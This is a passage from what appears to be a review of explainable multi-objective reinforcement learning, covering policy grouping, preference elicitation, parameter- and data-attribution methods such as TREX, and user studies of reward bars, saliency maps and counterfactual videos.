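The idea comes from HIGHLIGHTS, which makes short videos of an agent's most important moments. The researchers run each policy 50 times, pick the five states with the largest gaps and write their features into a matrix. They can then compare any two policies by the distance between their value vectors and the distance between their matrices.

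An evolutionary algorithm called PAN searches for groupings that are compact and well separated in both returns and behaviour. A grouping that scores well on one may score poorly on the other, so PAN outputs a small Pareto front of groupings. Measured by hypervolume, these were clearly better than the groupings from k-medoids, a standard method, on Lunar Lander (2.45 against 1.75) and about as good in three other environments.

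The researchers closely examined one environment, a motorway simulation in which the agent should drive fast, keep right and avoid collisions. All 12 policies avoided collisions. Groupings based only on returns and groupings based only on behaviour mostly agreed no better than chance. In PAN's compromise grouping, one group contained three fast policies. Two overtook quickly and flexibly, while the third always stayed far behind the car in front.

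For non-technical users, Osika and colleagues suggest showing only the most typical policy in each group. A user who saw only one of the three fast policies would miss this difference, which the method should reveal. The distance between matrices is also crude. It compares states position by position, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would look different. Mone and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to such design choices and works only where Q-values are available.

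### Working out preferences from comparisons

The owner still has to choose a policy from the short list. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) assume that each user has hidden weights and infer them by asking which of two policies the user prefers.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner values a parcel twice as much as a unit of charge but couldn't put a figure on it. The method starts with the best policy for each objective, A at (10, 1) and C at (3, 9), and the owner prefers A. This answer doesn't reveal how much better A is. The method therefore needs a "do nothing" policy worth zero on every objective, which here could be a cancelled shift. It asks the owner to compare C with a mixture that runs A on some shifts and cancels the others, and adjusts the share of A until the owner can't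 tell which is better. This happens when the mixture uses A on five shifts in seven, so

(5/7)(10w₁ + w₂) = 3w₁ + 9w₂

The solution is w₁ = 2w₂, which is the owner's true exchange rate. An ordinary single-reward algorithm can then find the best policy for these weights. With more objectives, the method adds policies whose value vectors are not combinations of the earlier ones and repeats the search for each.

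The number of questions is at most proportional to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. The guarantee on the result is weaker, because the bound on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one is proportional to the cube root of ε. Making that bound ten times smaller requires a user who notices differences a thousand times smaller. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

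The method also assumes that preferences are a weighted sum. Suppose the owner cares about the smaller of parcels and charge, so that A is worth 1, B is worth 4 and C is worth 3. The owner would prefer C to A, and would find A as good as a mixture that runs C on a third of shifts. From these answers, the method would calculate that a unit of charge is worth 4.5 parcels and recommend C, although the owner would prefer B. Nothing would reveal the mistake, because some pair of weights fits the answers perfectly.

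When a user compares policies, a table of actions for every state is unreadable, and a single run can mislead. A policy that alternates between good and bad runs might look excellent or terrible, depending on which run the user sees. Shao and colleagues therefore summarise a policy as at most k + 1 weighted runs whose weighted average return is exactly the policy's value vector. In their example, a driver could choose between a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours after an accident, and an underground train that always takes an hour.

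Such a summary preserves the averages but may lose the variation. If a robot's shifts end at (10, 2) or (2, 8) equally often and occasionally at (6, 5), the average is (6, 5), and a single shift at (6, 5) would count as a valid summary. This summary would mislead an owner who needs every shift to be balanced.

### Linking parameters to objectives

In *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025) look for an explanation in the parameters of the policies' neural networks. Their algorithm, LLE-MORL, links changes in these parameters to movements along the Pareto front.

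It first trains several policies with evenly spread weights. It then trains each one a little longer with slightly different weights and records the change in parameters, Δθ. If the new weights favour speed, for example, Δθ should be a direction that makes the robot faster and less economical. The algorithm creates further policies without training by moving different distances in that direction:

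θ + αΔθ

With d objectives it uses d − 1 directions. It tests the resulting policies, discards the dominated ones and briefly trains the rest.

This works well for finding policies. With a budget of a million steps, LLE-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all three two-objective tasks. On Hopper it reached 487,000, or 476,000 without the final training, while the best competing method reached 375,000. It also had the highest hypervolume on both three-objective tasks, but a competitor, MORL/D, had slightly higher expected utility on them.

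The link is less useful as an explanation. Like a slider that trades speed for energy, it helps an owner who wants a little more of one, but it doesn't show how the robot's movements will change. It also works only near the starting point, because the error grows with distance. Parameters also have no fixed meaning across policies. In a test on Swimmer, a briefly retrained policy and a separately trained one had similar returns but very different parameters. Xia and colleagues expect the structure to help people select policies but say that this was not their main focus.

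### Removing a behaviour and retraining

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present a method of the same name for finding which parts of a policy's behaviour produce its trade-off. The policy it explains, the *expert*, is a network that takes preference weights as input. They tested weights of (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), and analysed each setting separately.

For each setting, they record 25 runs of up to 500 steps, with 5 per cent random actions. They cut the runs into 20-step segments that overlap by five steps. The expert's own network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and the k-means algorithm groups similar segments into clusters. One cluster might contain the robot's long strides.

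The researchers then train a smaller network, the *original policy*, on all the segments, and one further network for each cluster with that cluster's segments left out. If Rᵢ is the original policy's return on objective i and Rᵢ′ the return without the cluster, the relative loss is

Δᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ′)/Rᵢ

A positive Δᵢ means that removing the cluster lowered the return. To measure how far the removal shifts the trade-off, TREX uses the score

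|w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂|

The paper prints Δ₁ in both terms, which must be a mistake, since every cluster would then score 0 at equal weights. The text describes a comparison between objectives, and the corrected formula, applied to the returns, reproduces all 12 scores for Swimmer and seven of the nine for Ant. The 12 scores for HalfCheetah instead match the unweighted difference |Δ₁ − Δ₂|, so they are not comparable with the others.

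The table gives the results at equal weights, with changes in return relative to the original policy. The objectives are speed and energy saving for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and distance along x and y for Ant.

| Robot | Cluster removed | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Printed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | +34% | −15% | 0.488 | 0.244 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | +24% | −6% | 0.297 | 0.149 |
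| HalfCheetah | 2 | −29% | +11% | 0.394 | 0.197 |
| Ant | 0 | −14% | −13% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Ant | 1 | +7% | +3% | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Ant | 2 | +9% | −4% | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Swimmer | 0 | −68% | +4% | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Swimmer | 1 | −26% | +1% | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Swimmer | 2 | +26% | 0% | 0.129 | 0.129 |

Videos of HalfCheetah show small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in clusters 1 and 2. As expected, removing cluster 0 made the robot faster and removing cluster 2 made it slower. (The paper's discussion reverses the result for cluster 0, stating that its removal saved energy and reduced speed.) But removing cluster 1 also made the robot faster, which is odd if that cluster contains fast strides. Perhaps those strides were still slower than the average segment.

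Removing clusters had much smaller effects when speed had a weight of 0.75. It changed each return by at most 5 per cent for HalfCheetah and 4 per cent for Swimmer. When speed had a weight of 0.25, removing clusters changed Swimmer's speed by between −28 and +23 per cent but its energy saving by less than 1 per cent.

In Ant, the largest effect occurred with a weight of 0.75 on y. Removing a cluster in which the robot ran quickly in the y direction cut the return on y by 61 per cent and on x by 15 per cent. Removing another cluster, in which the robot stood still, changed almost nothing.

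The running cluster had the highest score for Ant, 0.418, although both returns fell. Rajapakse and colleagues designed the score to identify removals that help one objective and hurt the other, but when the weights are unequal, a removal that hurts both can get the same score. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, a 20 per cent fall in both returns would score 0.1, and so could a gain in one and a loss in the other. Reporting the change in each return separately would be clearer.

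### Influence or lost data

Removing a cluster also leaves the new policy with less data, which might make it worse whatever the cluster contained. Rajapakse and colleagues raise this problem. When Ant did worse in both directions without cluster 0, they checked the videos, saw the robot moving diagonally at high speed, and concluded that this behaviour had served both objectives. That is plausible, but the videos don't show how much of the decline came from the missing behaviour and how much from having fewer examples.

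They regard opposite changes in the two returns as stronger evidence of influence. But HalfCheetah and Swimmer use more energy when they move faster, so any accident of training that slows the robot down will also tend to save energy. Such accidents would therefore be expected to produce opposite changes too.

The Swimmer results suggest that the accidents can be large. The original policy is meant to copy the expert, but at equal weights its speed return was 100, while the expert's was 130. The policy trained without cluster 2 reached 126, and its energy saving was also closer to the expert's. With a weight of 0.25 on speed, the original policy was 36 per cent faster than the expert, and removing either of two clusters brought the speed to within about 2 per cent of the expert's. If leaving out data can make the copy better, a difference between two copies is weak evidence about the expert.

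A fairer test would remove the same number of segments at random, retrain, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. If random removals changed HalfCheetah's speed by about 5 per cent, the 34 per cent change for cluster 0 would be convincing. The reported results include neither this control nor any measure of variation between training runs. For now, TREX is more useful for suggesting which behaviours to watch than for measuring their influence.

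### Testing many combinations

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) also studies the influence of training data, but to improve learning when objectives conflict. One of its two methods, a *routed ensemble*, trains a small set of policies and assigns each recorded run, or trajectory, to the policy that earns the highest weighted return on it. Each policy learns only from the runs assigned to it, so data that suits one preference doesn't worsen the policy for another. The ensemble had a higher hypervolume than the competing methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant.

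They also measure conflict by behaviour instead of returns. Their coefficient Γ compares how often each policy takes each action in each state with the average over all the policies. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if two policies never take the same action in the same state. In an experiment that moved two goals further apart, Γ rose from 0 to 1 and the benefit of routing rose with it.

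Their other method, *trajectory attribution*, is closer to TREX. The simplest version retrains without one trajectory and records the change in performance. This is slow, and it misses the combined effect of several trajectories. If two trajectories show the delivery robot using the same shortcut, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant, even though the robot would never learn the shortcut if both were removed. TREX partly avoids this by removing each cluster of similar segments together, but two clusters can still substitute for each other.

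Zhang and colleagues instead draw many random subsets of the data and estimate how well a policy would perform after learning from each. To avoid retraining, they start from a policy trained on everything and use its gradients to predict the effect of each subset. They then fit a curve that predicts performance from the list of included trajectories:

g(S) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖Sᵢ − S‖²)

Here S is a list of ones and zeros that marks which trajectories a subset contains, the Sᵢ are the sampled subsets, and γ sets how quickly the influence of a sampled subset fades with distance. The formula can represent trajectories that help only in combination or that replace each other, because it is not a sum of separate contributions from each trajectory.

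The published comparison applies the method to whole tasks rather than single trajectories. Each method ranks the tasks by their contributions and is scored on how well its ranking matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method scored 0.41 on a set of small grid tasks and 0.80 on ten robot tasks, while the best alternatives scored 0.37 and 0.71. The gap was far wider in an artificial environment with strong interactions between tasks, where the scores were 0.91 and 0.16.

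Random subsets also help with the problem of lost data, since one can compare subsets of equal size with and without a given trajectory. The gradient estimates are reliable only near the starting policy. Their error was around 2 per cent or less when the parameters changed by up to 1 per cent, and about 10 per cent when they changed by 5 per cent. The method also predicts only performance averaged over preferences, so a trajectory that helps speed and harms energy saving could appear to have no influence. TREX keeps the objectives separate and provides clusters that a person can watch. One could combine the two approaches by fitting one curve per objective to TREX's clusters. With only three clusters, there are seven possible training sets, few enough to retrain on every one.

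### What is missing

*Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rosero's plan for doctoral research, sets out six open questions. One is how to explain the reasoning behind each objective together with the trade-off between them. TREX, a later work that Rosero co-wrote, begins to address this question. The other five concern changing preferences, large numbers of objectives, users who want to adjust the trade-off, causal explanations, and agreed tests.

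TREX does not adapt easily to changing preferences because each analysis applies to only one set of weights. If an owner's weight on speed moved from 0.5 to 0.6, somebody would have to record new runs, cluster them and retrain all the networks, and the new cluster 0 might contain a different behaviour from the old one. Rosero suggests making networks that take preferences as input, such as PCN, easier to explain. The comparison method of Shao and colleagues would also need a new round of questions, since it assumes that the hidden weights stay the same.

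TREX's score compares two objectives at a time, so more objectives mean more comparisons. Rajapakse and colleagues propose extending the score to combinations of objectives, but ten objectives already make 45 pairs. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (2019) describes a matrix that quantifies how objectives relate to each other, which might help a user choose which pairs to look at first. Rosero suggests hierarchical or modular explanations. For the delivery robot, these might first compare service with safety, then split service into speed and customer rating.

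A causal explanation would have to show why a trade-off exists. HalfCheetah's returns show that faster policies use more energy, but an engineer might want to know whether the cause is the robot's body, the way it learned to run, or the formula for the energy reward. The engineer could change only the last two without building a different robot.

Researchers have no agreed test for these explanations and have so far judged each method by its own measure: the hypervolume of groupings, the number of questions a user must answer, or the size of a shift in returns. Measures for single-objective explanations may not carry over. Rosero gives the example of coverage, which researchers might need to assess separately for states and for objectives. None of these measures shows whether people choose policies that suit them better. Osika and colleagues propose testing this directly by having participants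 choose from the same set of policies with different kinds of information about returns, groups and behaviour, then comparing the quality of their decisions.

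## What studies with people have found

Several teams have tested reward decomposition on people by showing them an agent's Q-values for each reward type as a bar chart. Some asked participants to describe how the agent works or predict its next move, and others asked them to rank its priorities. A chart may help with one of these tasks but not another.

### Describing how an agent works

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. Their agent played the small strategy game with six reward types, in which it controls a tank with one object in each of the four quadrants around it and must attack one of them each turn. The objects are forts, towns, cities and enemy tanks. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. After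 destroying an object, it moves to a new map but keeps the damage it has taken.

All participants followed the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. At each decision they predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Along with the agent's action, one group saw reward bars for all four possible attacks, 24 bars in total. A second group saw saliency maps, which the researchers drew by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the Q-value changed. A third group saw both bars and maps, and a control group saw neither.

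At the end, participants described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers gave 25 per cent for each of four points: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, prefers attacking enemies to attacking friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for further insights and made small deductions for mistakes.

People who saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw no explanation (p = 0.005, meaning that if the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in about one study in 200). Neither bars alone nor maps alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. But when the researchers compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence of an effect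 (p = 0.0858).

Comparing everyone who saw the bars with everyone who didn't gives the better evidence for the bars, because about half of each group also saw saliency maps. However, people who saw both bars and maps could look at four rows of maps, rather than the one row shown to people who saw only maps, so the extra maps may account for some of the difference.

The tutorial's wording may also have helped, because it introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. One of the four points was that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who made this point had seen the bars. Some of those 36 may have got the idea from the tutorial rather than the charts.

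### A fault that only people with bars noticed

Anderson and colleagues' agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Yet its Q-values for harm to friends were often strongly negative even when it was about to attack an enemy. The researchers call this "paranoia" and attribute it to SARSA, whose Q-values account for the random actions an agent takes while exploring.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the agent loses 100 points for attacking a friend, that two of the four objects on every map are friends, and that the agent acts at random on 10 per cent of its turns. It will attack a friend by accident on 5 per cent of turns and so lose an average of 5 points per turn. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, three further turns add about −12 to the Q-value for harm to friends, whatever the agent attacks now. The chart still includes this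 −12 after exploration ends and the agent no longer attacks friends by accident.

All eight participants who noticed the paranoia had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, all eight would fall into the half of the sample that saw them only about once in 300 times. The researchers picked this remark from 18 kinds they had counted, which makes the result somewhat less striking. They also report that 10 of the 15 people who noticed the agent becoming reckless near death had seen saliency maps, but chance could easily produce that split.

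The participant with the highest score suggested that the agent attacked the largest enemy fort to take heavy damage and die sooner, because the fault led it to predict that living longer would bring more harm to its friends. If so, the fault affected the agent's choices as well as its charts.

This is the most direct evidence that reward bars can help non-experts find a fault. But it comes from a single accidental fault, which only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars noticed. A stronger test would give some participants agents with known faults and others sound agents, then count the faults they find and their false alarms.

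### Predicting the next action

The same study found little evidence that bars help people predict what an agent will do. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so only earlier explanations could help them. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session.

At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the agent's own health was important in that decision, and that people needed the saliency maps to see this.

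Bars did seem to help at the three decisions with an enemy tank on the map, where both groups that had seen bars did better than both groups that hadn't. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Many people found this hard to believe, particularly when the tank was threatening a friendly city, and at one such decision 77 per cent of all participants were wrong. The bars may have helped because none of the six reward types was for tanks.

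At three other decisions, the people who had seen both bars and maps did worst and the control group did best. A control participant could apply a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen. At every decision, the group with both explanations needed more extra time than the bars group and the maps group combined. It also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

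*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same 124 people more fully, so it is not an independent replication. When explaining their predictions, the group with only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. Many people who had seen bars instead imagined the next chart and chose the attack with the best imagined bars. This did not clearly make them more accurate. Between them, the two groups with bars had the highest accuracy at five decisions, and the group with only saliency maps also led at five. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether reward bars help people predict actions.

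### Ranking an agent's priorities

The strongest results for reward bars come from a different task, in which people identify an agent's top priority. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran one study with a motorway simulation, Highway, and another with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They recruited 164 people online for each study and kept 127 for Highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too fast.

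The motorway agents earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane, in proportions that differed between agents. One agent, "Fast and Furious", received 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-hand lane. The Ms. Pac-Man agents differed in how much they valued normal pills, power pills and ghosts. For each pair of reward types, participants had to say which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

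The researchers also wanted to know which moments of an agent's behaviour people should see. Some participants saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks states by the gaps between their Q-values. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers measured the gap between the best and second-best actions instead of the best and worst, because the game has redundant moves that the agent ignores. For comparison, other participants saw randomly chosen moments from recordings, and these mostly showed typical behaviour. Two of the four groups also saw reward bars. Those groups saw still images, because bars are hard to read beside a moving picture, and the other two saw short videos.

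Reward bars improved the rankings in both studies. Each group with bars did better than each group without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 on the motorway and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. People without bars had the advantage of video, so the format can't easily explain this result. HIGHLIGHTS helped people without bars in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway, perhaps because driving allows fewer distinct kinds of behaviour. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to reward bars made no significant difference overall in either study.

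HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when two priorities were close. The table shows how many people gave the right answer in two such cases.

| What participants saw | Fast and Furious: speed before lane changes | Ghost-hunting agent: ghosts before normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

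For Fast and Furious, the difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. In the ghost-hunting case, no group did better than guessing, and adding the bars to HIGHLIGHTS made almost no difference.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have suited reward bars too well. Participants had to rank three reward types, and with one bar for each type, they could often read the answer from the heights. In Ms. Pac-Man, the bars also showed participants part of the evidence the researchers had used to decide the correct answers. The researchers could not infer the agents' preferences from the size of each reward, because the maze contains far more pills than ghosts, so they observed the agents' Q-values and actions instead.

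The agents also used HRA, whose separate values need not match the rewards an agent will collect. Septon and colleagues checked that an HRA agent earned about as much on the motorway as an ordinary agent. That comparison tests how well the agent drives, but not whether its separate predictions are accurate. A participant could therefore rank the priorities correctly and still expect the agent to earn rewards that it would never receive. The motorway charts also had no bar for collisions, although every agent lost 3 points for a crash, so nobody could tell from them how much priority an agent gave to safety.

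### Adding videos of what would have happened

Bars show what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not what it will do next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that adds this information. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once, lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps, and shows the result alongside what happens after the preferred action. In the motorway example, a viewer sees two cars start from the same spot and move apart.

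The choice of moments also mattered here. When the researchers picked states with large gaps in Q-values, the car corrected the forced action so quickly that the two courses were almost identical. They instead chose moments after which the two courses led to states with very different values.

In two studies with three motorway agents, participants again judged which reward type an agent prioritised. In the first, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw three kinds, one for each agent.

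| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part in both studies (p < 0.001). In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so they could have improved with practice, but the first study doesn't have this problem. The difference between bars and COViz was not significant. Bars did better than summaries in the first study, but this result is reported without a significance test. Amitai and colleagues describe bars and COViz as better than guessing. That is plausible only if participants had a third answer available, as in the earlier motorway study, because guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

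These agents again had separate outputs in the style of HRA, and their charts again had no bar for collisions. The result is still encouraging, because videos can correct a false impression from the bars. If a chart shows a large predicted reward for the right-hand lane but the car stays on the left, a viewer has reason to doubt the chart.

Amitai and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Anderson and colleagues' finding that two explanations can overwhelm people. But Amitai's participants saw bars for only two actions, with three reward types each, and could look back at them while answering. Anderson's participants saw 24 bars and several rows of maps under a time limit.

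### Saliency maps and predictions without reward types

Saliency maps have generally helped less than reward bars. Septon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS summaries brought little benefit. They suggest that people can see from a map what affects the agent's decision but find it hard to infer how.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people recruited online had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of a single decision, answering four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5,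 how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals. People seem to have had their own ideas about which parts of the screen should matter for each goal, and these parts differed from the ones that affected the network.

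None of the four explanations split the reward by type. The second comes closest to reward decomposition, but it breaks the expected reward down by time step. With it, people identified the agent that wanted to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, 50.5 per cent of the time. The average for the other three goals was about 30 per cent, because they all produce positive rewards and differ only in how much and how often. A bar labelled "ghosts" would have made the task much easier. The result suggests that much of a reward chart's usefulness comes from the names of the reward types, though a direct comparison would be needed to confirm this.

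### Questions from software engineers

People who build agents have different needs from people who only observe them. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023), Metzger, Laufer and colleagues tested a dashboard called XRL-DINE on 54 software engineers. Most were students or researchers, and only 11 per cent worked in industry. The agent managed a web application by adding or removing servers and showing more or less optional content, and it had to balance user satisfaction, revenue and running costs.

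The dashboard shows Q-values for each reward type in two bar charts. One is the ordinary chart, and the other subtracts the worst action's value from every bar of the same type, so that no bar is negative. For the delivery robot's choice at the junction, the second chart would give the left turn 5 for delivery time, 4 for customer rating and 1 for battery, and the right turn 6 for collision risk and 1 for noise. The totals of 10 and 7 still differ by 3, and the trade-off is easier to see. But this chart would no longer show that both turns carry some risk of collision, so there is good reason to keep the ordinary chart too. The dashboard also marks moments when the agent was uncertain between actions.

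Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about why the system was in a certain state, why the agent had preferred one action to another, and which goal it was pursuing. They did not see the reward function. On average they answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 21 per cent for random guesses, and took a little over a minute per question. The 22 people who correctly answered all the questions about the introduction averaged 82 per cent.

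Engineers can evidently get information from such a dashboard, but the study doesn't show how much the reward bars helped. It had no comparison group, because Metzger and colleagues thought people without the dashboard would have no realistic chance of answering the questions. A dashboard without reward bars would have been a fairer comparison, and they suggest that future studies test the components separately. They designed the dashboard for debugging, but the questions were about the agent's reasons and didn't require anyone to find an error.

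### Satisfaction, confidence and effort

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. In Septon and colleagues' motorway study, satisfaction and confidence were about the same in all groups, although people who saw bars ranked the priorities better. In Ms. Pac-Man, average satisfaction was 4.93 out of 7 for people who saw only random moments and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three groups. The group that saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos was about as satisfied as the groups that saw bars, despite doing worse.

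The mismatch between what people preferred and what helped them answer correctly was sharper in Amitai and colleagues' second study. Participants gave the most correct answers with bars and COViz combined, yet 53 per cent ranked the combination last of the three explanations, and 57 per cent ranked COViz alone first. One person called the combination too confusing. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the training videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When people felt very confident about an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time.

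When engineers were asked about XRL-DINE, 64 per cent of their answers about its usefulness were favourable, as were 53 per cent of those about its ease of use. Such ratings may indicate whether engineers would adopt a tool, but not whether it would help them understand an agent better.

Reward bars also take effort to read. On a standard workload questionnaire given by Anderson and colleagues, participants who had seen bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The researchers suggest letting users call up explanations when they need them. Shorter explanations might also help. The bar charts in these studies showed every reward type the agent had learned to value separately. An MSX leaves out the types that a decision doesn't depend on, but none of the teams tested whether it would be as informative with less effort.
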